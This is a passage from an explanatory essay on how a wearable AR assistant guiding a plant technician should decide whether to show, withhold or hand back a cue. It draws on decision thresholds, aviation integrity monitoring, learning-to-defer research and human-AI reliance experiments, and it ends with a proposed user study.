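Let p be the chance that a cue is right. A right cue brings a benefit B, such as the time the technician saves by not having to search. A wrong cue causes a loss C, but only if the technician follows it, which happens with a share f of wrong cues. Right or wrong, the cue also costs K in attention. On average, showing the cue is worth

pB − (1 − p)fC − K.

Showing nothing is worth zero on this scale, so the assistant should show the cue only if the total is positive. Solving for p gives

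p > (fC + K) / (B + fC).

Suppose B is 5, C is 45 and K is 1. If the technician follows every wrong arrow, the threshold is 46/50, or 0.92. If the technician follows only one wrong arrow in five, the threshold falls to 10/14, or about 0.71. The earlier arrow, with a 77% chance of being right, should stay off the display in the first case but could appear in the second.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the arrow points to a toolbox, and following a wrong one wastes only 5 units, the threshold falls to 0.60 even for a technician who follows every arrow. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that the same function needs different thresholds in daily assistance, industry and healthcare. When the technician already has a hand on valve 12, an arrow pointing to it brings almost no benefit. K is then larger than B, so the threshold is above 1 and the assistant should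 show nothing even if it is certain.

This rule assumes that p is calibrated. An assistant that states 95% but is right 88% of the time would clear the 0.92 threshold and lose an average of 2 units per arrow. The rule also assumes that a wrong cue loses only K if the technician rejects it, although people in the toy-block search experiment took about 40 seconds to reject a wrong arrow. Finally, it treats each cue as a separate event, but one wrong arrow can change how the technician treats later ones.

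The rule also assumes that a technician without a cue makes no mistakes. If an unaided technician closes the wrong valve 4% of the time, showing nothing has an average loss of 0.04 × 45 = 1.8, and the threshold for a technician who follows every arrow falls from 0.92 to about 0.88. Less certain cues can therefore still help people who make more mistakes on their own.

### The drawing changes the threshold

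The right confidence threshold depends on f, so no single threshold suits every cue. In the search experiment, people followed 87% of wrong arrows and 57% of wrong pictures. If nothing else in the formula changed, the thresholds would be 0.91 for arrows and 0.87 for pictures, but the other numbers would change too, because the picture also made people slower.

Designers face the same trade-off whenever they try to make people check. Suppose adding "Check tag: 12" to the arrow leads the technician to reject four out of five wrong arrows. Checking takes time, so the benefit of a right arrow falls from 5 to 3, and the extra words increase the attention required from 1 to 1.5. The threshold is now 10.5/12, or 0.875, compared with 0.71 if checking took no time or extra attention.

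The plain arrow is worth 50p − 46 on average and the arrow with the words is worth 12p − 10.5, so the two are equal when p is about 0.93. The assistant should show the plain arrow above that value, the arrow with the words between 0.875 and 0.93, and neither below 0.875.

These numbers are invented, and f is the hardest to guess. Telling students that their cues might be wrong did little to stop them following wrong arrows, so a designer can't assume that a caution on the display will lower f to one in five, and has to measure it for each drawing.

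### How a landing system withdraws guidance

Aviation already has a system for removing doubtful guidance. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) operates, improves GPS positions over North America and warns aircraft when those positions are not good enough. Ground stations at precisely surveyed sites collect GPS signals, central computers calculate the errors, and satellites broadcast corrections to aircraft. According to the FAA's *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008), WAAS can guide an aircraft down to 200 feet above the touchdown point.

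Integrity monitoring determines whether the pilot may rely on the guidance. According to GPS World, the system first flags satellite measurements that are unsafe to use and gives an error bound for each of the others. Each aircraft then combines those bounds into a protection level, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed.

The aircraft compares this with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the approach. The FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions* gives limits of 40 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically for LPV, a type of approach with precise vertical guidance. The vertical limit is 35 metres for LPV approaches that continue below 250 feet. For a less demanding type of approach, the horizontal limit is 556 metres. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the guidance is no longer valid for that approach.

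The warning also has to arrive quickly. LPV requires a time to alert of 6.2 seconds, according to Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures*. In that time, an aircraft at 140 knots on a three-degree descent flies about 450 metres and loses about 23 metres of height.

This rule is cautious. Suppose the vertical error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 metres. The error will exceed 5.33 standard deviations, or 32 metres, about one time in ten million, so the protection level is 32 metres and the vertical guidance stays. If the satellites move into a less favourable arrangement and the standard deviation rises to 10 metres, the protection level becomes 53 metres and the guidance must be removed, even if the actual error at that moment is only 2 metres.

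Such cases are apparently the norm. Inside GNSS also reported that nobody had yet observed a vertical error above 12 metres in the system's operation. If so, the position was probably fine whenever pilots lost vertical guidance because the protection level was too large. Aviation accepts this because C is a crash, and because a pilot without vertical guidance can break off the approach. But too many unnecessary losses would make the system useless, and an FAA study of approaches down to 200 feet has separate requirements for hazardously misleading information and for false alerts.

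Pilots can also see when guidance is lost. Garmin's *Loss of SBAS*, a page from a manual for cockpit displays, describes what happens on one type of approach if the corrections fail before the final descent. The vertical indicator shows "NO GP", meaning no glidepath, and the name of the approach type turns amber. The pilot must then acknowledge a message before continuing with horizontal guidance only.

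### Why a language model has no protection level

Engineers can bound GPS errors for aircraft because ground stations at surveyed positions receive many of the same signals as aircraft nearby. Any difference between a station's measured position and its surveyed one is an error. An assistant reading a half-painted tag has no comparable reference to confirm that the tag reads 12, and the model's confidence comes from the same process that may have misread it.

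GPS errors also vary in size. A position 5 metres off is better than one 30 metres off, and an approach can allow for both. But if the assistant marks valve 13 instead of valve 12, it has marked the wrong valve, and the closeness of the numbers makes the error no smaller.

Conformal prediction does not solve this problem. The earlier example needed 99 labelled tags for 90% coverage. To limit misses to one in ten million, engineers would need about ten million labelled tags, and the guarantee would still apply only to tags similar to those.

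An alert limit could still work for the arrow's position. With the handwheels 7 cm apart, a natural limit is 3.5 cm, where the arrow is equally close to both. The earlier 95% circle, with a radius of 2.6 cm, is within that limit, so the arrow could stay. For the same tracking error at two metres, a 99.9% circle has a radius of 3.9 cm, so a designer who wanted that much certainty would have to hide the arrow until the technician moved closer. At 1.5 metres, the radius shrinks to 2.9 cm and the arrow can return. This check covers only where the arrow is placed, not whether the assistant read the tag correctly.

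### Does a blank display mean that all is well?

The main objection to withholding cues is that people may take a missing cue to mean there is nothing to see. Suppose the assistant marks leaks as a technician walks past 1,000 pipe joints, 20 of which leak. The camera has a clear view of 800 joints, and steam hides the other 200. Leaks make steam, so the hidden joints are more likely to leak, and ten of them do. The assistant marks nine of the ten leaks it can see and shows nothing anywhere else.

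An unmarked joint in clear view then has about a 1 in 800 chance of leaking. In the steam, the chance is 1 in 20, about 40 times higher, yet both joints look the same on the display. A technician who has seen the assistant catch leaks all morning has good reason to trust a blank display for joints in clear view, but not for those in the steam.

No experiment seems to have measured how often wearers misread a blank overlay in this way. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment with simulated tank icons, missing icons hurt performance less than false ones did. But the participants' whole task was to find tanks, so they had to keep looking whether or not an icon appeared. The technician may be walking to another job and would look at the joints only if prompted.

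Older cockpit instruments have a similar weakness. The FAA's *AIM* (2015), a manual for pilots, explains that a direction finder tuned to a radio beacon has no "flag" to warn of a false bearing. The needle can point steadily the wrong way, so the pilot has to keep listening to the Morse code that identifies the beacon. Another kind of station may stop sending its code during maintenance, and pilots can interpret that silence because a working station sends its code all the time.

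An overlay could use the same idea by showing a small "watching" symbol only while the camera has a usable view. The symbol's disappearance could alert the technician that the view had failed. It would also disappear if the software crashed, when the system might be unable to show a warning message.

The assistant also needs to keep track of why it is silent. *APM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch first-person video, instructs the model to stay silent if the evidence is insufficient, if the relevant condition has not been met or if the wearer could not act on the message then. The model must return a reason with its decision, and a designer could use that reason to decide what the wearer sees. For example, an empty display is accurate when the camera has a clear view and there is no leak, but misleading when steam blocks the view.

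### Silence, a visible mark or a voice?

The assistant should show nothing when the wearer is not expecting a cue, because a notice about every pipe it cannot assess would be distracting. Once a technician has asked a question or has been following arrows from valve to valve, showing nothing is a poor choice. The missing cue could mean that the job is finished, that the answer is still on its way or that the assistant has failed to produce one.

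A visible "no guidance" state removes that confusion with little downside. It should name the missing guidance, as "NO GP" does, so that the technician does not disregard the rest. For instance, if "No valve position" appears in a fixed spot, the technician can tell that the arrow is gone but the instruction about valve 12 still applies. The message has to stay off the pipework, since a grey cross on a handwheel would look like an instruction about that wheel. It also has to be rare enough for the technician to notice it. If steam would keep the message on for most of a shift, it would be better to turn the function off for that room.

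A spoken notice can reach a technician who is looking at the wrench, but it may arrive too late. A technician can start turning a wheel in about the time it takes to say "I am no longer sure which valve this is." In *EgoVoice*, Kim (2026) trained an assistant to speak while watching recordings of people doing manual tasks with a human instructor. Even in the version with better timing, 28% of the instructions that matched one of the instructor's were still playing when the person began the relevant action. The figure was 62% for a system that converted another assistant's text into speech.

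The best combination therefore depends on what the technician is doing. If the technician is still looking for the valve, a visible message is enough. If the guidance fails when the technician's hand is already on the wheel, a short tone should come first, followed by an explanation on the display. Once the assistant withdraws the arrow, the technician also has to decide what to do next, and the assistant may have to help with that decision.

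### Stopping the flicker

The assistant's confidence changes from moment to moment as the head moves and the light changes. Suppose it takes the values 0.91, 0.93, 0.91, 0.94, 0.91, 0.97, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.91. With a single threshold of 0.92 for showing an arrow, the arrow appears and disappears three times. Each change draws the eye, though the assistant has almost no new information.

Engineers usually fix this by setting separate thresholds for turning on and turning off, as in a thermostat. If the arrow appears at 0.96 and disappears below 0.92, it appears and disappears only once over the same nine readings. The lower threshold is the break-even point from the formula, so the arrow never stays on at an expected loss. However, some useful arrows stay hidden. An arrow with a confidence of 0.95 would be worth 1.5 units on average, but it cannot appear unless the confidence has already reached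 0.96.

An assistant can also wait for several readings to agree. In *Pro²Assist*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that shows step-by-step help on RayNeo X3 Pro glasses. It records a new step only when most of its recent predictions are of that step, and it does not repeat a message if neither the step nor the wearer's progress within it has changed. Together, these checks cut how intrusive people found the assistant by more than half. Without them, its accuracy in identifying the current step fell by more than 20%.

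The second check would not prevent every flicker, because it compares each prediction only with the one before. If the predictions alternated between two steps, the assistant would treat each one as new and show its message. Waiting for a majority of the last five readings prevents this, but at one reading a second, a real change takes three seconds to register. That delay is acceptable before showing an arrow, but an arrow that has become unsafe should disappear immediately.

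Smoothing also doesn't help when an assistant is consistently wrong. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested models that checked a cooking video every five seconds to see whether a step was finished or had gone wrong. If 7% of checks caused a false alarm and the errors were independent, a one-minute step with 12 checks would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. An untrained small model raised a false alarm in 56% of the steps that contained no mistake, but in 83% of those steps the alarm came at the first check. A longer wait would have removed some of these alarms, but a model that misjudges the scene from the start may well repeat the error at the next check.

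### How well do assistants choose between speech and silence?

Deciding when something is worth showing is the hardest part. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading models on guiding a simulated person through 120 tasks. At each turn, the model could give guidance, stay silent or declare the task finished. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 41.7% of the tasks. In the category closest to this decision, where the model had to warn the person before a mistake without interrupting needlessly, it succeeded in 50% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%.

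Each category had only 20 tasks, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%. Success depended only on the final state of the objects, such as whether the fridge was closed, so an assistant that talked too much could still pass. The simulated person was another AI model instructed to follow the guidance, which makes f close to 1. A real person might have ignored some of the advice, both good and bad. The 12 models did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Google's Gemini 4, which may do better.

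Every second, Kim's assistant had to choose whether to speak or listen. In the version with better timing, 48% of its remarks began at nearly the same time as one of the instructor's, and it matched 29% of the instructor's remarks. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 0.324. Three commercial voice services scored at most 0.03, mainly because they wait for the user to speak. These figures probably understate performance a little, since a remark can be useful even when the instructor said nothing. But the people in the recordings could not react to the assistant, so its bad advice had no consequences.

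Xu and colleagues' system scored highest. On moments selected from public videos, it was right about whether to offer help 86.9% of the time, with missed prompts and false prompts each below 8%. Those two percentages must be shares of all moments, because if fewer than 8% of the moments that called for help were missed, and fewer than 8% of the others brought a false prompt, accuracy would be above 92%. So at least 5% of all moments brought a false prompt. At that rate, an assistant that checked 100 moments in a task would produce at least five unnecessary prompts, before its repeat check removed any. There could be more in a real task, where long stretches call for no help.

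A system can also score well on measures like these through good timing alone, without understanding the scene. Chen tried a rule that ignores the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step finished at 30 seconds. Its F1 score for detecting mistakes was 0.373 on one benchmark, while the best published result was 0.27. The rule was useless as an assistant because it confirmed no correct steps in time. None of Kim's six comparison systems was such a timer, so it is unclear how much of the 0.324 a timer could match.

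Tests in which silence is the only right answer are harder to pass by luck. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes 69 videos in which the event the assistant is waiting for never happens. JoyAI-VL, a system built for live interaction, spoke during 89.9% of them. The benchmark covers video in general, and sport is its largest category, so the rate could differ for someone working on a pump. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), which tests assistants in everyday situations, also finds that current models do not make well-calibrated decisions about whether and when to respond.

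A designer can make the assistant speak less by raising its threshold for speaking. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry in which the assistant chose about every eight seconds whether to interrupt or stay silent. Its developers separated that choice from writing the message, which gave them a setting they could adjust and improved the score considerably. But a threshold helps only if the assistant's confidence is higher for good messages than for bad ones. When Song and colleagues deleted replies at random, the systems they traced kept silent more often but missed more events, and adjusting one system's own threshold produced the same kind of trade-off. Deleting only the unnecessary replies removed the problem without affecting timing, but the researchers needed the answer key to identify those replies.

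Training can make the confidence more informative. Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally long after a step began. Only one moment in each pair called for a response, so the model had to use the picture rather than the elapsed time to tell them apart. In new pairs, it gave the finished step the higher score 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 66% for a model without this training. For mistakes, the figure rose from 59% to between 75% and 77%, so the model still ranked about one pair in four incorrectly.

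## How should the assistant hand a decision back?

When steam hides both tags and the assistant has removed its arrow, somebody still has to choose a valve. Deferring means explicitly handing that decision to the wearer or another person, along with the information they need to make it, whereas withholding only removes the guidance. If the display shows "You choose the valve: tags hidden, 12 is on the left", the technician knows that the decision is theirs and where valve 12 is.

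### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, engineers train a model to pass on the cases that a person would handle better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the job between a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the person should answer. Training tries to minimise

P(model answers and is wrong) + P(person answers and is wrong).

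The best possible rejector passes on a case whenever

P(person is right) ≥ P(model is right),

with both probabilities judged for that particular case. There is no fixed confidence threshold. If the assistant is 62% sure of the half-painted tag, it should defer to a technician who can scrape off the paint and be right 95% of the time, but not to one who could only guess. Designers can also add a cost for asking, so that the person has to be better by some margin.

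Training both parts together can also change what the classifier learns. If technicians read tags almost perfectly but confuse similar pumps, a small model on the glasses should use its limited capacity to learn to tell the pumps apart and leave the tags to the technicians.

The method needs records of what people decided in similar cases. It also assumes that either the model or the person makes the final decision, but a technician wearing glasses always turns the wheel themselves. Still, people followed 87% of the wrong arrows in the toy-block experiment, so an instruction on an overlay can be close to a decision.

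### Is the person free, alert and asked in time?

The basic method assumes that the person is available and attentive, and that asking late does no harm. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of availability. In its model, deferred questions join a queue, so the threshold for deferring depends on how many are already waiting.

Suppose one control-room engineer answers questions from several technicians and takes two minutes over each. Each minute of waiting loses 1 point, a wrong answer loses 20, and the engineer is always right, as Saketos and colleagues also assume. With no queue, asking loses 2 points, which is worthwhile if the assistant's chance of being right is below 90%. With three questions ahead, asking loses 8 points and the threshold falls to 60%. The assistant would send the half-painted tag, at 62%, to the engineer in the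 first case but not in the second. Even then, 62% isn't good enough for an arrow, but the assistant could outline two valves instead of making the technician wait eight minutes.

People also get tired. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated experts whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls as they handle more cases, in one example from 95% to 50%. Their system counts the cases it has already passed to the expert and may keep a hard one if the expert is too tired. It outperformed methods that ignored fatigue, but the experts were simulated and did not recover within a session. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets experts' availability and accuracy change together. In its hardest setting, an expert's answers can drift between perfect and random.

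Timing matters most for the technician. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) compare the expected results of deferring now and of waiting one more step. They warn that deferring too late can cause irreversible harm, while deferring too early burdens the expert. If the pump's switch is by the door, the assistant should ask "Is the pump stopped?" there. If it asks at the valve, the technician has to walk back, and if it asks after the technician has turned the wheel, the question is of little use.

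### What happens when people are told to decide?

Many evaluations of deferral assume that people handle deferred cases as well as they would without an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians treating patients described in an online survey. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. For some clinicians, the system hid its doubtful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong, and showed "the model defers to you" instead.

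| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, it did not prompt unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed ones as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions still on display. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for part of the difference.

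An earlier experiment had a better result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on every photograph, but participants were told this for only half of them. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred, perhaps because the message made them concentrate harder. When they were also shown the AI's doubtful answer, their accuracy fell back to about 59%.

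The clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and deferrals for others, while each photograph involved only one question. An overlay will often resemble the clinicians' case, with arrows on several valves and none on the doubtful one. The technician could then assume that the unmarked valve needs no action. The assistant should therefore name the open decision, as in "Valve 14: not checked, you decide", and leave out its best guess.

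### Showing the problem or giving the order

A status display shows what is happening and leaves the response to the person, while a command display recommends a response. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder compared the two. The experiment used the kind of icing aid that later helped pilots when it displayed changes in its confidence.

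Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches and on the tail in another eight, and did not form in the other four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. The aid was right 70% of the time. Recovering from a tail stall requires nearly the opposite actions to recovering from a wing stall, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous.

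Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without the aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. Weighted by the aid's reliability, the overall stall rate with the aid was about 39%, higher than without it. If the 18% and 89% rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% rate without it.

Those figures do not separate the two displays. With both, pilots given wrong information performed worse than they did unaided, but the harm was greater when the information came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. With a status display, pilots still had to work out the response, which gave them a chance to notice inconsistencies. Bragg and colleagues conclude that commands may be better when a problem is urgent, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favour status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very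 serious.

If the assistant has misread the pump's state, the command "Close 12" and the status message "12 feeds the pump, which is running" are both wrong. But the technician can hear whether the pump is running, so the error in the status message is easier to notice.

### The route that pilots preferred

An assistant can also hand back a decision by showing the available choices. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022), a study at Delft University of Technology, compared three map displays below the windows of a helicopter simulator. All three showed the helicopter, its targets and areas of bad weather. An advisory version added a suggested route. A constraint version instead marked every safe turning point and used ellipses to show how much distance each would add.

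Eight pilots used each display in two situations that the software could not handle properly. In one, the shortest route ran between two storms and needed two turns, but the software searched only routes with one turn. In the other, the software did not account for a new storm that appeared on the map, so its suggested route ran straight through the storm.

| Pilots choosing the best route | Plain map | Suggested route | Constraints |
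|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between storms | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New storm | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The suggestions caused the harm, and the constraint display was no better than the plain map. Pilots found the constraint display hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much". Their formal workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays, though seven or eight pilots are too few to rule out a real difference.

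No pilot followed a faulty suggestion into bad weather. But when a new storm made the suggested route obviously wrong, half of the pilots still went round on the suggested side, which was longer. Friesen and colleagues think the route still on the screen influenced them. The assistant should therefore remove its old arrow before handing over a decision, since even a technician who knows the arrow is wrong may be influenced by it.

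Pilots still preferred the suggestions, even with the new storm. Many did not realise they had missed a better route, so their preference may reflect how easy the display was to use. The suggestions were useful in ordinary conditions. Over the whole course without a new storm, no pilot using them overestimated how far the fuel would last, while pilots made four such errors with the plain map and five with the constraints.

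### How much warning does a handover need?

Automated cars have to hand over control while moving, so researchers have studied how to prepare drivers for it. In one experiment that Kunze and colleagues review, an uncertain-looking face appeared on the instrument panel in critical situations. Drivers who saw it paid more attention to the road and drove more safely after taking over. In the experiment with seven certainty bars, drivers took over faster and also spent longer on other tasks beforehand. They may have used the bars to judge when they could safely look away.

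Drivers had to look down at the instrument panel to see the face or the bars, and Kunze and colleagues warn that switching attention like this makes it easier to miss critical events. An overlay shortens the glance, but checking it still takes time. If a technician checks a gauge for half a second every ten seconds, they look at it for 5% of the job to save perhaps a few seconds at a rare handover. That could be worthwhile in a car at speed, but a technician who can stop and think has less to gain.

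These experiments do not show how many seconds a technician needs. The warning has to come early enough for the technician to notice the message, understand it, decide and act. If those steps took 1, 3, 4 and 2 seconds, the assistant would have to hand over the decision at least ten seconds before the deadline, or about ten metres from the valve at a slow walk. A continuous display could shorten the first two steps by showing on the way to the valve that the tags are unreadable, but it would not help the technician read them.

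### From an instruction to a handover

An assistant doesn't have to choose between giving an instruction and handing over everything. It can fall back in stages, each leaving more of the decision to the technician:

| Stage | What the technician sees | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | an arrow on 12 and "Close" | the assistant is sure enough for an arrow |
| Options | thin outlines around 12 and 13, and "Find 12" | the right valve is almost certainly one of a few |
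| Evidence | "12 feeds the pump. Pump state unknown." | the assistant has useful facts but no sound recommendation |
| Handover | "You decide how to isolate the pump. Diagram out of date. Control room can help." | the technician or someone else is better placed to decide |

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The icing experiment supports moving from an instruction to evidence when there is time. The case for options is weaker, since the constraint display did no better than a plain map. A set of options can also leave out the right one, so the technician should always be able to answer "neither".

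The assistant should go straight to the stage that fits. Otherwise, a technician could waste time rejecting an instruction and then two options before learning that the diagram is out of date. At the handover stage, the message should state the decision, the reason for handing it over, any deadline and who can help. The technician should then confirm that they have taken over the decision. Until then, the assistant should assume that nobody has taken it over, and advise leaving the valves alone if that is safe.

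### Two seconds left

Suppose the technician grips wheel 13 and will turn it in two seconds, just as the assistant works out that it is probably the wrong valve. Options, evidence and a handover message would all take too long to read. Trained captains using a HUD took about four seconds to respond to an engine-fire alert. Handing the decision back now would make the technician responsible without giving them time to decide.

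A short tone and the word "Stop" are more likely to stop the technician's hand, though even they may come too late. Stopping is also easy to reverse. If closing the wrong valve is 45 times as bad as a needless pause, a warning that works is worth giving whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 46 (about 2%). In practice the threshold should be much higher, because at 2% nearly every warning would be false and the technician would learn to ignore them. Once the hand has stopped, the assistant has time to show the two options.

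Sometimes there is no safe pause, for instance when a pipe bursts and one of the two valves must close immediately. The assistant can still compare its accuracy with the technician's, as in learning to defer, but it has to use the technician's accuracy when given only two seconds. Someone who would be right 95% of the time after scraping off the paint may now be guessing, with a 50% chance of being right. Showing an arrow with a 62% chance of being right is then better than handing the decision back, although 62% would be far too low on an ordinary job. An emergency shut-off that does not depend on reading tags would be better still.

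### A novice at the valve

A new technician may not know whether closing an inlet valve can damage a running pump, even with plenty of time to decide. Showing that the valve is on the inlet side and the pump is running does not help a technician who does not know what those facts imply. Explicitly handing over the decision does not help either, because the technician may be less likely than the assistant to choose correctly.

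Experiments on deferral give some reason to take extra care with inexperienced people. In Bondi and colleagues' study, the AI's answers swayed people more when they were unsure of their own. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians missed a larger share of the needed treatments after a deferral than without AI. The increase was 13 percentage points among those who had never used a decision aid at work and 2 points among those who had. Experience with AI may not explain the difference, because the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

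The pattern was less simple for length of training. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. Hiding those predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points for the first group but only 2 of the 10 for physicians. In both groups, the share of needed treatments missed was about 10 points higher after a deferral than without AI. These differences are only suggestive because Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare the groups.

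A novice can read a tag as well as an expert can, so the assistant can leave that question with them. It should send the question about the pump to the control room, along with the camera image and whatever it knows about the pump. If waiting is safe, the novice needs one plain instruction: "Leave both valves. Control room is checking." If the control room engineer has a long queue, the novice may wait eight minutes beside a valve that an experienced colleague would have closed in one minute.

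## How could a design be tested?

The outlines, warnings and handover messages suggested for the technician draw on experiments with different tasks, people and devices. To compare them properly, a team would have to try them all on one job, with the same mistakes in the same places.

### A headset experiment to build on

*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that another team could adapt. Thirty-two people wearing an Apple Vision Pro stood in a real two-floor building and had 20 seconds to pick which of four coffee machines would get them a cup soonest, counting the walk and the queue. The headset showed the machines and queues either at full size through the walls or on a flat map. In half the trials, it also marked one machine as an AI's suggestion. These suggestions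 came from a script that, in every eight trials, picked the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once.

| | Flat map | View through walls |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without suggestions | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with suggestions | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Bad suggestions accepted, average out of three | 0.72 | 1.41 |

(The best machine scored 1 point and a middling one 0.5.)

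People scored 0.18 lower with the view through the walls than with the map when they had suggestions, and 0.22 lower when they didn't. The trials without suggestions therefore show that the gap came mainly from the display, not the AI. For people who looked through the walls, suggestions raised the median score by 0.20 when they were right and lowered it by 0.16 when they were wrong. With the map, neither effect was significant. People were about equally confident in all four conditions, so a questionnaire about confidence would have missed these differences.

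Liu and colleagues left out the trials in which people ran out of time. When people were given suggestions, they ran out of time in 19 of 256 trials with the view through the walls and eight of 256 with the map. In a plant room, failing to decide in time can be as bad as a wrong decision, so a new experiment should count such trials. It would also have to add displays of uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues deliberately omitted to keep the comparison simple.

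### Five displays, forty jobs

A team could build a mock plant room with dry pipes and pairs of similar handwheels. Each participant would be assigned to one of five groups and do 40 jobs, such as isolating a pump. A script would fix the assistant's recommendation and confidence for each job in advance, with high confidence on 32 jobs and low confidence on eight.

| Group | When the assistant is confident | When the assistant is doubtful |
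|---|---|---|
| No aid | job card only | job card only |
| Plain cue | arrow and instruction | arrow and instruction |
| Drawn doubt | arrow and instruction | outlines, a region, a question or a clock, to suit the doubt |
| Withheld cue | arrow and instruction | "No guidance" |
| Deferral | arrow and instruction | "You decide", with the reason and any useful facts |

The assistant makes the same mistakes and is uncertain at the same points in all four groups that have one, so these groups differ only in how the display handles that uncertainty. Comparing the last two groups shows whether the reason and the facts are worth the time they take to read. The group with no aid should wear the headset too, with its display blank, so that its weight and narrow field of view affect everyone.

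Each participant should test only one design. Someone who has learned from handover messages that the assistant makes mistakes may then check a plain arrow more carefully, which would make the plain arrow look safer than it is.

### Eight mistakes

The assistant makes eight mistakes in the 40 jobs, two of each kind. It is doubtful about one of each pair and confident about the other.

In an identity error, the assistant misreads a tag and puts the arrow on valve 13. In a position error, it reads the tags correctly but the arrow lands on the wrong wheel. With the plain arrow, the two errors look the same, so people should follow it about equally often in both cases. A large difference would suggest that the team had made some valves harder to check than others.

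For an advice error, the arrow is on the correct valve but the pump is still running, which the participant can hear. For a delay error, someone has moved a marker on the pipework since the camera last recorded it, so the instruction is out of date. A careful participant must be able to catch every error, because otherwise catching one would depend on luck.

The assistant is also doubtful on four jobs where it is right, so half of its doubts are justified. Of its 32 confident recommendations, 28 (87.5%) are correct. The four confident mistakes look the same to all four aided groups. If people who see doubt drawn in the display follow more of these mistakes than people who see plain arrows, the marks have made them trust unmarked recommendations too much.

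An error rate of 20% is far too high for a product, but at 2% most participants would see one mistake or none. Frequent mistakes probably make people warier, though, so the experiment would understate how often they follow a wrong arrow in normal use.

Payment can make mistakes matter to participants. Liu and colleagues paid them 20 cents for each best choice. A valve experiment could pay 20 cents for a correct action and deduct $1.80 from a bonus for a wrong one. These amounts match the nine-to-one ratio of harm to benefit in the earlier example of when to withhold an arrow.

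### What to record

The main results are the share of jobs that end with the right action and the time each job takes. The team also needs to know how people decided what to do. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-reliance rate as the share of trials in which someone acts on a stale or incorrect overlay without checking it independently.

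The rate of false reliance depends on the denominator. If a person follows two of eight wrong cues without checking, that is 25% of the wrong cues but 5% of the 40 jobs. The withheld-cue and deferral groups see four wrong cues, because the display removes the other four. People in these groups cannot rely on a cue they never saw, but they can still turn the wrong wheel. The team should therefore compare the groups on final actions in the doubtful jobs and on false reliance in the confident ones.

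People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct cues. A display that made people check everything would cause little false reliance, but they might also override good advice or take so long that nobody would wear the glasses. Removing a correct cue should also make work slower or less accurate on the four jobs where the assistant recommended the right valve but was unsure of it.

An eye tracker can show whether someone looked at the tag before turning the wheel, but only if the tag is well away from the arrow. A tag 10 cm to one side of the arrow is nearly six degrees from it when viewed from one metre. A look at the tag still does not prove that the person read it. The team could put a small flap over some of the tags and record who lifts it. Lifting a flap takes longer than glancing, so the jobs with flaps are better for comparing groups than for estimating how often people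 normally check.

### One surprise per person

On the last job, a leak starts beside the valve, in plain view. Nobody has mentioned leaks, and the participant can finish the job without noticing it. The team then asks an open question about anything unusual. They decide before the test which answers count as noticing the leak.

The surprise should be something in the room, such as a leak, rather than a message on the display. In the flight simulator studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 41% of both first and later events inside the cockpit. Only the first leak tests inattentional blindness, because someone who has seen one will look for another.

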